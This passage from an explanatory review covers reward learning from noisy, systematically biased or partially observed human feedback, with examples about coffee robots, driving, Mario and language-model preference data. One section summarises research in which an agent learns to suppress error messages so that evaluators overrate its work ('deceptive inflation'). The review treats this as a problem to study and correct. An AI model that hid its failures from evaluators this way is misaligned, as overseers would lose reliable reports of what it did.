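Flipping 10 per cent of labels, chosen by length, harmed plain DPO more than flipping 40 per cent at random. Dr.DPO withstood 10 per cent of length-based flips but did worse than plain DPO at 20 per cent, probably because the model learned to prefer short answers and then gave less weight to the correct labels that contradicted this preference.

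GAPO was the best method in most rows, but much of its lead is unrelated to noise. It was already 3.5 points ahead of DPO on the original labels, and it lost slightly more accuracy than DPO between no flips and 40 per cent random flips. Its weights also detect errors poorly. In a separate run with 20 per cent random flips, Cho and colleagues found that 30 per cent of the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs had flipped labels, while the other 70 per cent were clean. GAPO also takes about twice as long per training step as the simpler method it builds on.

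### Comparing each label with its neighbours

A label can also look suspect because similar answers have different labels. Pan and colleagues build on this idea with *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for matching two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. One collection contains the answers with their recorded labels, and the other contains the same answers with the model's predictions. The difference between two items is the difference in meaning between their answers plus the gap between the label and the prediction.

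Suppose the owner rates ten trips. Five go over the laptop, and all get "bad". Of the five that go around it, four get "good" and one gets "bad" by mistake. A model that has learned the general pattern predicts "good" for every trip around the laptop. The mistaken label then has no close match, because the model predicts "good" for the nearby trips and "bad" only for trips that are far away. If the method has to match every item, it forces the model towards the mistake. Pan and colleagues require it to match only a fraction κ of the items. With κ at 0.9, the closest overall matching leaves out the mistaken label.

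They flipped labels in the training sets of HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and tested on unmodified labels. Their method reduced the mean squared error of ordinary training from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It also beat 15 other ways of handling noisy labels, though the best of those came close, at 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062 respectively. Most of the gain came from leaving items out, and the method still reached 0.065 on HelpSteer without any measure of meaning.

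The best κ was roughly one minus the share of flipped labels, so this approach also needs an estimate of the noise. The test may also have favoured the approach, because the measure of meaning came from an existing reward model already trained on other preference data. And if most people make the same mistake about similar answers, the wrong labels agree with their neighbours and the correct ones look wrong.

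### Cutting away reward functions by vote

A learner can keep every reward function that fits the answers so far, instead of adjusting a single reward model. Each comparison removes the functions that disagree with its answer. This is efficient if all the answers are correct, but one wrong answer permanently removes the true reward function.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the cuts in batches and allows for some errors. Each label in a batch counts as one vote for every reward function that agrees with it. With a batch of N labels and an assumed error share γ, the method keeps a function if it gets at least (1 − γ) × N votes, rounded down. If N is 10 and γ is 0.2, a function needs eight votes, so the method keeps the true reward function even if any two labels are wrong. It doesn't need to model how errors arise or identify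 them, unlike filters that train a second network to separate right labels from wrong ones. But each batch removes fewer functions, so the learner may have to ask more questions.

A neural network has too many possible settings to list, so the program keeps a sample of 16 networks that pass the votes. It asks only about pairs on which these networks disagree substantially.

Xie and colleagues tested batch cutting with simulated teachers. On a walking task, a robot that used the true reward scored 473. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, batch cutting scored 417 and a standard Bradley-Terry method scored 277. On a pole-balancing task, the scores were 111 and 43, compared with 149 for the true reward. With no flipped labels, the two methods did about equally well on both tasks. Performance suffered little when batch cutting allowed for more errors than there were, but it dropped sharply when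 the method allowed for none and 20 per cent of labels were wrong.

These tests suited the method because the researchers flipped labels within each batch and set γ to the true error rate. A real person's mistakes are not spread evenly across batches. If each label has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, about a third of batches of ten will contain three or more errors, and under the exact rule, any such batch eliminates the true reward function. A cautious user would therefore set γ well above the average error rate. The questions may also get harder as training goes on, because the remaining reward functions differ mainly on near-ties, where people make the most mistakes.

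### Learning from "slightly better"

Graded answers give some information about which labels to trust. A person who says "much better" is less likely to have the order wrong than one who says "slightly better". A common approach is label smoothing with a different ε for each grade. Afsharrad and colleagues cite a version that treats the four grades, from strongest to weakest, as 95, 85, 75 and 65 per cent certain. By the formula above, these certainties limit the margin to 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

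These percentages may not fit the annotators. Afsharrad and colleagues' model instead learns the cut-offs between grades from the data. Trained from Llama 3.1 on human labels, it averaged 84.3 per cent on a reward-model benchmark, compared with 72.2 per cent for the version with fixed percentages. But when they started from Zephyr, the model with learned cut-offs averaged 76.8 per cent and the fixed version 80.7 per cent, so learned cut-offs are not reliably better.

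The Llama version ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that ignored the grades. The average margin on those errors also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5. The smaller margin would be valuable because confident errors do the most damage in later training. But the two models may use different reward scales, in which case part of the drop only reflects smaller rewards overall.

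To test robustness, Afsharrad and colleagues added noise to the human labels. Moving every label one grade up or down at random made no clear difference to the score (84.6 per cent), but the shifts had no consistent direction and so averaged out, which weakens this as evidence of robustness. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random grades lowered the score to 80.4 per cent, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7. With seven possible grades, including a tie, a random replacement reverses a preference three times in seven, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses about 11 per cent of all labels. These noise levels are therefore milder than the flip rates in the other experiments.

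### Do more comparisons wash out the noise?

If errors are random, collecting enough labels should make their effect negligible. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how quickly this happens when a system uses a learned reward to choose better answers.

Their argument treats training as a selection problem. Suppose the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The best of n random answers is then, on average, about s × √(2 log n) better than a typical one. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and reveals nothing about the rest. The improvement in true reward therefore cannot exceed

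s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K measures how far training may move the model from its original behaviour.

The same limit applies with and without Bradley-Terry errors, and Aouad and colleagues also prove that a learner can achieve this rate of growth despite them. The learner compares each answer with many others and scores it by its share of wins, so the mistakes average out. As the data grow, the loss from noise becomes negligible.

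They tested the prediction with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. The gain in true reward closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. When simulated Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6 per cent of the labels, the same curve still fitted with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.96.

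More data helps, but very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41 per cent. If noise reduces a system's gain by 10 per cent at 10,000 comparisons, the formula implies that the system needs about 87,000 to make up the loss. It may therefore be cheaper to improve the labels than to collect more of them. The theory also assumes that errors are independent and that their probability depends on the reward gap, so it doesn't cover mistakes that people share.

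A system should search harder for high-scoring answers only as its data grow, with K increasing roughly in line with log M. If it searches harder than that, it increasingly selects answers whose scores are mistakenly high.

### Using feedback only to explore

All of these methods use people's answers to define what counts as good. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) gives the answers a smaller role. In its method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), feedback affects where a robot explores but not what it learns to aim for.

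The robot starts with a target state, such as a block in a certain place. People see two states that it has reached and say which is closer to the target. A Bradley-Terry model turns their answers into a closeness score. The robot then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a state it has already reached that has a high score, and returns there.
2. It tries random actions from that point, which may take it closer to the target.
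3. It learns from everything it did, by treating each state it reached as if that had been the goal.

The third step makes the method tolerant of errors. If the robot meant to reach the shelf but ended up at the sink, its actions are still a correct example of how to get to the sink. This step doesn't use people's answers, so a wrong answer can lead the robot to explore the wrong corner of the room, but the robot won't learn from it that the corner is the target. If the answers are useless, learning slows down, but the robot can still explore at random.

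The researchers collected feedback from 109 untrained people in 13 countries. In simulation, robots learned long tasks such as stacking blocks and crossing a large maze. Real robot arms learned to draw the letter U and to pick up and place objects. HuGE reached its targets faster than the methods the researchers compared it with.

This tolerance depends on someone specifying the target correctly at the start. HuGE also learns only how to reach a state, so it can't represent a preference about the route. If the target is a cup of coffee on the far side of the table, paths A and B both reach it, and the robot would not learn to keep the coffee away from the laptop however many votes B received.

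## What if the errors are systematic rather than random?

Most of the corrections described so far rely on mistakes cancelling out or on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. Neither helps when a person always errs in the same direction. Such a person may be perfectly consistent, so the learner has to work out whether the pattern reflects a goal or a bias.

### One behaviour, many goals

Suppose the coffee robot's owner guides the arm along path B every time. More than one explanation fits this behavior. The natural one is that H1 is true and the owner picks the better path. The owner could also have the opposite weights, +1 for time and +2 for the laptop, and always pick the worse path, since those weights give path A a score of 5 and path B a score of 4. Or the owner might have no goal at all and go around the laptop out of habit.

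Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The learner observes only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.
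2. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
3. A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this. Suppose we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must generate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three useless pairs come close to that minimum. In the first, the planner ignores the reward, which is zero everywhere. In the second, the planner maximises immediate reward, and the person gets 1 for doing whatever they in fact do. The third is the second with both signs reversed.
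4. The true pair is probably more complex than these, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, it must explain why irrelevant numbers sway people's offers more for chocolate than for wine. And however complex it is, reversing the signs of its planner and its reward gives a pair that is about equally simple.

A robot that adopted the second useless pair would copy its owner's behavior, including the mistakes, and one that adopted the reversed version of the truth would deliberately carry coffee over the laptop.

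Step 2 has a one-line proof, but the claim that the true pair is more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it partly by pointing out that nobody has found a simple recipe for separating people's goals from their biases. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. The sign reversal causes trouble even if the conjecture is false.

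Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's goals and biases all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, and they hope that a few modest ones would be enough for a machine. Two are enough in the coffee example. The first is that the owner picks the better path more often than the worse one, which rules out both the anti-rational owner and the indifferent owner. The second is that the reward depends only on time and the laptop, which rules out a reward for "whatever the owner does". The Boltzmann model with a positive β makes the first assumption, and the linear reward function makes the second. The argument therefore doesn't rule out reward learning, but the learner can't test these assumptions using behaviour alone.

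### Does it help to ask?

The formal argument also covers spoken instructions such as "Keep drinks away from electronics", because speech is behaviour too. An anti-rational owner who wanted coffee carried over the laptop would say whatever served that goal worst, which might be that same sentence.

Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that people can settle the matter by describing their own rationality. People tend to overlook their own biases, and their answers about their values change with the order of the questions. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what the rational choice was in a well-known puzzle, and some participants changed their minds after the two argued for one of the answers.

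Explanations can still help in practice, because they require different assumptions. The robot needs a model of the owner's foresight and motor control to learn from how the owner guides the arm, but to learn from the remark it mainly needs to assume that the owner is sincere and knows what matters. Someone too clumsy to keep the cup away from the laptop can still say that the laptop matters. If the owner says so and then guides the cup over it, the conflict is evidence of a slip or a bias, though the robot still has to decide whether to believe the remark or the guidance.

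The reasons people give can also show how they reached a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a strong hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, because he played confidently, that his hand is better. Her move is the same in both cases, but a sincere explanation would describe the reasoning behind it. Explanations can also be misinterpreted, for example by assuming that someone who is speaking plainly is deliberately teaching.

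### A short-sighted driver

If the learner has the right model of a person's bias, the bias can make the person more informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed this in *Human irrationality* with simulated people. They took the equation a rational planner uses to value each state and changed one part at a time, making the simulated people short-sighted, optimistic or biased in some other way.

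In one simulation, a driver is merging into a lane with two other cars. The driver has one of four reward functions, and the learner has to work out which. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars under all four, so the learner finds out almost nothing. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead goes off the road to overtake the car in front if the reward function gives enough weight to speed, and otherwise merges.

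| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the reward | Similarity of learned and true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

In the middle column, 0.69 is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The last column shows results from a second learning method, where 1 means that the learned weights are in exactly the right proportions. The short-sighted driver is informative because the driver's behaviour changes when the reward does. An owner who sometimes errs reveals the size of the laptop weight for the same reason.

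The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. In another of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a person walks across a grid with a nearby reward and a distant one. Suppose the nearby reward is worth 1 and the distant one 4. Someone who looks only four steps ahead doesn't see the distant reward, so they walk to the nearby one. A learner that knows this concludes only that the nearby reward is worth something. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model treats the walk as a choice between the two rewards. With a β of 10, the value that Chan and colleagues used, and ignoring distance and risk, it gives that choice a probability of

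1 / (1 + exp(10 × (4 − 1)))

which is about one in ten trillion. The learner therefore all but rules out the truth and concludes that the nearby reward is worth about as much as the distant one, or more.

Chan and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch did far more harm than the biases themselves. It could leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting belief. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors. Assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness, such as a steep discount on later rewards instead of a fixed horizon, was also better than assuming Boltzmann errors.

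Irrational people can be more informative than rational ones, but this depends on the bias and its strength. In randomly generated environments, all but one of the biases made people more informative at one or more strengths, though many other strengths made learning harder. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they teach robots, but they did not test this on anyone.

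### Why a fitted β did better

Ghosal and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since a learner that fitted β to each simulated person performed well with short-sighted people but not with optimistic ones. One difference is that Chan and colleagues kept β at 10. With a β of 0.1, the walk to the nearby reward has a probability of 43 per cent, so observing it barely changes the learner's belief.

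The two teams also measured success differently. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, which can be zero even if the learner favours the wrong reward function, as long as that function leads to the right actions.

Fitting β does not recover the extra information in a bias. A learner with a low β treats driving off the road as noise, but under the correct model it is a sign that the driver values speed. Ghosal and colleagues' learner did even better when it was given the exact biases.

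### Which wrong models leave the reward usable?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a learner with a wrong model of the human would conclude from unlimited data. They used two standards for whether the learned reward is good enough. The weaker one requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the robot can't find the best policy.

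| What the learner assumes | When the best policies are still right | When the whole ranking is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann errors | If the person takes the best action more often than any other | Only if the person makes Boltzmann errors, with any β |
| Perfect choices | Never | Never |
| Maximum causal entropy, where people value both reward and keeping their actions random | No simple rule | Only if this model is right, though the weight on randomness may be wrong |

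Under the Boltzmann model, a wrong β does no lasting harm, because with unlimited data it only rescales the learned reward. Someone who picks the worse of two actions one time in five, whatever the stakes, meets the weaker standard because they usually choose the better action. They fail the stronger one because their error rate doesn't depend on how much better that action is, so the learner finds the right action but misjudges the size of its advantage. The short-sighted walker fails both standards, because the action they usually take is not the best one in the long run.

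Skalse and Abate also prove that almost any human model fails if it is wrong about what the person's actions lead to, or if it has the wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Modellers often choose this rate somewhat arbitrarily. But these results concern exact guarantees, so if the true rate is 0.99, a model that uses 0.98 fails just as one that uses 0.5 does. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct rate to give a similar reward function, though they leave that question open.

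Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study the effect of small errors in the human model. They measure the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the real and the assumed probability of what the person does. They prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

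The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, like the position of an arm. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model in every situation but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward weights is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. If the owner held the cup 12.3 centimetres from the laptop, the constructed person would be especially drawn to exactly 12.3 centimetres, but not to 12.2 or 12.4. This spike in probability is so narrow that the model's average error stays tiny, but all the learner's data come from it. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

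The encouraging result rules out these spikes with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, once a change in the reward has made an action less attractive, more of the same change must not make it attractive again. In their example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

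The number c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the human model also halves the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in grid worlds and in the game Lunar Lander, with simulated biases and with demonstrations from real people. They also give a simple navigation task where the condition does not hold.

This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' results, because modelling the short-sighted walker with a β of 10 is a large error. The walker goes to the nearby reward every time, but the model gives that choice a probability of exp(−30), so the KL divergence in that state is 30. At that divergence, the bound allows a very large error in the inferred reward.

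### People repeat their mistakes

The Boltzmann model treats each choice as independent, so someone who took path A yesterday is no more likely to take it today. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that people are more consistent than that. In their example, a commuter takes route A four days in a row although route B is better. If the reward is already known, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day.

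Their alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

P(policy) is proportional to exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The person picks a policy once, usually a fairly good one, and keeps to it. Each action is then evidence about which policy they picked, and helps predict the next action.

This could also change what the coffee robot learns about the reward. Suppose the owner guides the arm along path A on four mornings, and β is 1. Under the ordinary model, each trip multiplies the odds on H2 by 2.7, so after four trips they are 55 to 1. Now suppose the model assumes that the owner has one of two habits, "always A" or "always B", whose probabilities depend on the reward per trip. The first trip makes the odds 2.7 to 1, but the next three leave them unchanged, because they only confirm the habit. A learner with this model would be much slower to mistake a habit for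 a strong preference.

There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a short list of random numbers as input. Each list produces a different policy. Training rewards the network for policies that do well and for variety among them. When the system observes a real person, it estimates which lists fit that person's actions so far.

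In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, the method predicted real players' actions far better than the Boltzmann model, and about as well as a model that had learned by imitation from much more human data. It adapted to a player within a single game of less than three minutes. The hope that it will also improve reward learning is untested, because the reward was known in these tests. The method also assumes that people's habits are fairly good, so it would be slow to recognise a habit that greatly reduces reward.

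### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

Another option is to collect examples of how people behave under known rewards and let a neural network find the connection. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do this in three steps:

1. They collect many tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true reward.
2. One network condenses the behaviour in each task into a list of numbers. A second network takes that list and a state, and predicts the state's reward. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error.
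3. For a new task, the system observes only the behaviour and predicts the reward of any state.

The system does not need a description of the bias. In simulated tests, a robot arm had to reach a target, and some of the scripted demonstrations systematically headed for the wrong place. The system could still infer nearly the right reward because the examples showed how the wrong place related to the right one. It could learn from an anti-rational owner in the same way.

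The system can also learn from gestures. In a harder task, the arm had to pick up and place an object, but the demonstrations only reached towards the target and never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrations made no progress.

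Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the inferred reward converges to the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. No method can do better on average from the same behaviour. The main condition is that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples, so the theorem does not cover an optimist if the system learned from short-sighted people.

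This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, because the system learns from known rewards as well as behaviour. The difficulty is obtaining those rewards. Here a simulator supplied them, and most of the tests used 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations each. With people, researchers could assign goals, as Ghosal and colleagues did, but as in that study, people might not treat an assigned goal like their own. The system also made mistakes about states that its labelled sample did not cover, and robots sometimes exploited these mistakes.

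### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Some systematic errors arise because people have a limited or misleading view of what happened. The labellers who watched from a misleading camera angle may have judged sensibly from what they could see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a system learns from such judgements.

In one model, the evaluator sees an observation, such as a video or a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator then compares options by their expected reward under that belief, with Boltzmann errors. An ordinary learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats the feedback as a judgment of what really happened. With unlimited data, the reward it learns measures how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator.

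In one example, a software agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install a second program. The evaluator sees only the log. Compared with stopping after the driver, a failed installation costs 5 units of reward. The agent can suppress error messages, but a hidden failure costs an extra r, because nobody knows to fix it. A log that reports only the driver's success could mean that the agent stopped there, or that it tried the second program, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of p, the log looks worth −p × (5 + r). A visible error message looks worth −5. Hiding the error therefore looks better whenever

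p < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the agent has an incentive to hide failures unless the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure that a short log conceals one.

More suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the second installation is so likely to fail that the agent should stop after installing the driver. A very suspicious evaluator will read the short log as a sign of a hidden failure and give it a low rating. The agent then learns to attempt the second installation anyway and show the full error messages, because the evaluator rates even a visible failure above a short log.

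Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation*, where the evaluator overrates the agent's behaviour more than they would overrate the best behaviour. The second is *overjustification*, where the agent gives up true reward to avoid being underrated. They prove that if an ordinary learner with unlimited comparisons learns a suboptimal policy, that policy must show at least one of these problems. The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation. It does not require the agent to intend to deceive.

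### Modelling what the evaluator believed

If the learner is given the evaluator's beliefs after each observation, it can apply the feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believes occurred instead of the actual behaviour. This recovers the true reward function unless that function could be changed without changing the evaluator's expected reward for any observation.

There is such a change in the example of the hidden errors. When the second installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The comparisons therefore determine only the average reward of the two cases, weighted by the evaluator's belief. A learner could assign a very high reward to success with messages off and a low one to success with messages on, and then learn to switch them off. The problem disappears in a similar example with a different program, because the evaluator's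 other judgements help to determine the rewards of the states involved in the ambiguous log. Lang and colleagues also prove that, when no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the reward.

Writing down a probability for every sequence of events an evaluator might imagine is unrealistic, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features. The true reward is a weighted sum of the real features, and the evaluator's rating is a sum, with the same weights, of the features they believe are present.

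Suppose H1 is true and the coffee robot's owner rates three recordings. In the first two, the arm hides the laptop, and the owner assumes that the cup did not pass over it.

| Recording | Real time and laptop features | What the owner believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A, laptop hidden | 3, 1 | 3, 0 | −3 |
| Path B, laptop hidden | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | −4 |
| Path A, laptop visible | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | −5 |

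From the first two ratings, an ordinary learner infers a weight of −1 for time and 0 for the laptop, which is H2. Adding the third rating changes the best-fitting laptop weight to −1, which makes the two paths tie. A learner that models the owner's beliefs also infers the time weight from the first two ratings, but treats them as uninformative about the laptop. It then infers the correct laptop weight of −2 from the third rating.

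In general, this works if the features that the evaluator believes the rated examples have can be added and subtracted, in some proportion, to give the real features of every possible behaviour. Lang and Forré describe an evaluator of computer code who misses a security flaw. If none of the rated examples contains a flaw that the evaluator notices, the learner may conclude that flaws are good. One example with a flaw that the evaluator notices is enough to fix this. Evaluators therefore don't have to catch every flaw, as long as they catch some and the learner knows which.

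A rating of −3 for path A could come from an owner who overlooked the laptop or from one who doesn't mind the risk, and the learner can't tell which from the rating alone. Lang and Forré show that the learner does not need an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. A broader model works if it can reproduce every combination of true rewards and ratings that the exact one could, and if the ratings still determine the reward. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain the features that people care about. A broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the exact one, so it may need more rated examples. Lang and Forré have not yet tested the idea.

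## How can an agent learn from an explanation that names no particular state?

In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn by being told. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, review the research that followed and divide advice into two kinds. *Contextual advice*, such as "turn left", is incomplete, and the learner fills in the rest from the current situation. *General advice*, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left", contains everything the learner needs, so people can give it before training starts.

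"Mario should jump on enemies" falls between the two. It leaves out the distance and the speed. The speaker wasn't talking about a particular situation, so the learner can't take these values from the current one and has to get them elsewhere.

One solution, the *behaviour route*, is for the agent to try the advised action wherever the object appears and learn from experience where it works. In the other, the *reward route*, the agent treats the explanation as evidence about a reward weight, updates that weight, and then plans as usual. The weight applies in every state, so the agent does not have to work out where the explanation holds.

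### Trying the advice everywhere

In 2016, Krening and colleagues used explanations to guide the agent's behaviour, with a method they call *object-focused advice*. The method pairs a type of object with an action, such as enemies with "jump right" or coins with "move right". *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) describes it in full.

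The agent keeps a separate table for each type of object. Each row stands for a position of the object relative to Mario, and each column for an action. The entries are *Q-values*, which estimate how much reward the agent will collect in total if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. After each move, the agent updates the relevant entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state)

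Here α sets how fast the estimate changes (0.1 in this study), and γ sets how much later rewards count (0.95).

When Mario meets an object in a new position, the agent adds a temporary value of +2000 to the action the person advised and −2000 to any action the person warned against. These values are far larger than any reward in the game, so they determine the agent's choice at first. Meanwhile, the agent keeps updating its ordinary Q-values based on what happens. After following the advice a set number of times in that position, the agent removes the temporary values and relies on the Q-values alone.

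Krening and colleagues give 25 tries as an example. With a learning rate α of 0.1, 25 updates move a Q-value about 93 per cent of the way to a steady target, so by then the agent has a fairly good estimate of the advice's value in that state.

The agent keeps a separate count for each position. If the advice for coins is "jump right", Mario tries it 25 times with a coin up and to the right, where it works, and another 25 times with a coin down and to the left, where it doesn't, so the agent learns where the advice holds. One participant advised jumping quickly to the right near Goombas, a common type of enemy, and didn't have to describe where the Goomba should be. The agent learned that this worked when the Goomba was to Mario's right, neither too close nor too far away. It also learned not to jump when the Goomba was directly overhead, because Mario would hit his head on it.

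When several objects are on the screen, the agent adds up their values for each action. Suppose a person advises Mario to move right for coins and jump right for enemies, and warns him not to move left near coins or walk rightward into enemies. The table shows Krening and colleagues' example with one coin and one enemy.

| Action | Coin, at first | Enemy, at first | Total at first | Total after learning |
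|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 0 | +2000 | +2000 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Move right | +2000 | −2000 | 0 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Move left | −2000 | 0 | −2000 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

The two warnings start out equally strong. The agent then learns from experience that running into an enemy is far worse than missing a coin, so moving left comes to rank above moving right.

The agent also makes random moves throughout training, 80 per cent of the time at first and 15 per cent later on. Advice affects only the remaining moves, even when the agent has advice for every object.

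### What five people said about Mario

Krening and colleagues tested the method with five people, who first played the game until they were comfortable with it. Each person then explained it in three ways. First, they answered the question "Can you explain to me how to play Mario?" in their own words. Next, the researchers asked for one action per object, in the form "When Mario encounters an object, he should do this action." Finally, participants filled in a survey that showed pictures of the objects and a list of actions.

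Everyone talked about objects in their spoken explanations, often in broad groups such as "enemies" or "things coming at you", and nobody gave a distance, a speed or any other number. They also described actions at a higher level than the game's controls. "Get the coin" is good advice wherever the coin is, but the agent could only choose between moves such as "jump right" and "jump left", and advice to make either move would be wrong half the time.

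Some gaps and errors were systematic. Almost nobody explained how to deal with steps, presumably because it seemed obvious. Chasms were the leading cause of death, but no one gave advice about them in free speech. Many participants described tunnels to secret levels, which exist in other versions of the game but not this one. The least experienced player gave the most detail, including which key to press, and sometimes named the wrong key after describing the action correctly.

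The structured question raised the number of usable sentences from 19 to 27, but almost all the advice was now "jump", and a player who only jumps straight up eventually loses the level. Krening and colleagues suspect that people had to think so hard about the form of their answers that the content suffered. The survey also asked for one action per object, but participants didn't have to remember the objects or phrase an answer, and their advice was varied again. This supports the explanation, although the participants had also had more practice by then.

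### Telling advice from warnings

A program that processes free-form speech has to work out whether "walk right into an enemy" is something to do or avoid. Krening and colleagues used a *sentiment analysis* tool, which estimates whether a text is positive or negative. They treated positive and neutral sentences as advice and negative ones as warnings.

The sentiment tool was trained on film reviews, but advice about Mario often mentions things that sound bad. For example, the tool marked "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as negative. In free-form speech, only 47 per cent of the sentences it marked negative were warnings.

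The researchers therefore split each negative sentence into clauses and reclassified it as advice if at least half the clauses were positive or neutral. The sentence about holes now counts as advice because the mention of the holes sounds negative but the instruction to jump does not. Splitting raised overall accuracy from 56 to 83 per cent on free speech and from 50 to 86 per cent on structured answers.

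The accuracy figure for structured answers is less impressive than it looks because only 4 of the 44 sentences were warnings. A program that labelled every sentence as advice would have been right 91 per cent of the time. Sorting is more useful for free speech, where people mix advice and warnings.

Misclassifying an explanation does limited damage in this method. If the agent classifies "Do not walk right into an enemy" as advice, Mario will walk into enemies until the temporary value expires. He will then avoid them because the agent has learned that walking into them hurts him.

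### Good, hostile and mediocre advice

Krening and colleagues tested how well the advice worked by training one agent on each participant's survey answers. The survey had already matched objects to actions, so the experiment did not test the whole process from free speech to behaviour.

After 400 rounds of training, the agent with the best advice fell into about 16 per cent of the chasms it met, compared with 34 per cent for an agent without advice. The researchers judged whose advice was best by how well the agents performed, so this is the best of five results, not what a typical person's advice would achieve. Even this agent kept falling into chasms, partly because its tables didn't record Mario's speed, so it couldn't distinguish between slow and fast approaches, which need different jumps.

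One of the researchers also wrote deliberately hostile advice. The agent that received it soon recovered and ended at 34 per cent, the same as the agent with no advice.

Mediocre advice could be harder to overcome than very bad advice. Suppose untried actions start with a Q-value of 0, the advised action is worth 5 and the best action is worth 10. Once the temporary value expires, the agent still prefers the advised action, because 5 is better than 0. It will discover the best action only through random moves, which become rarer over time. If the advised action is worth −50 instead, every untried action looks better, so the agent drops the advice at once. Mario's momentum makes the best action even harder to find, because some actions help only if the agent repeats them, and random moves seldom repeat.

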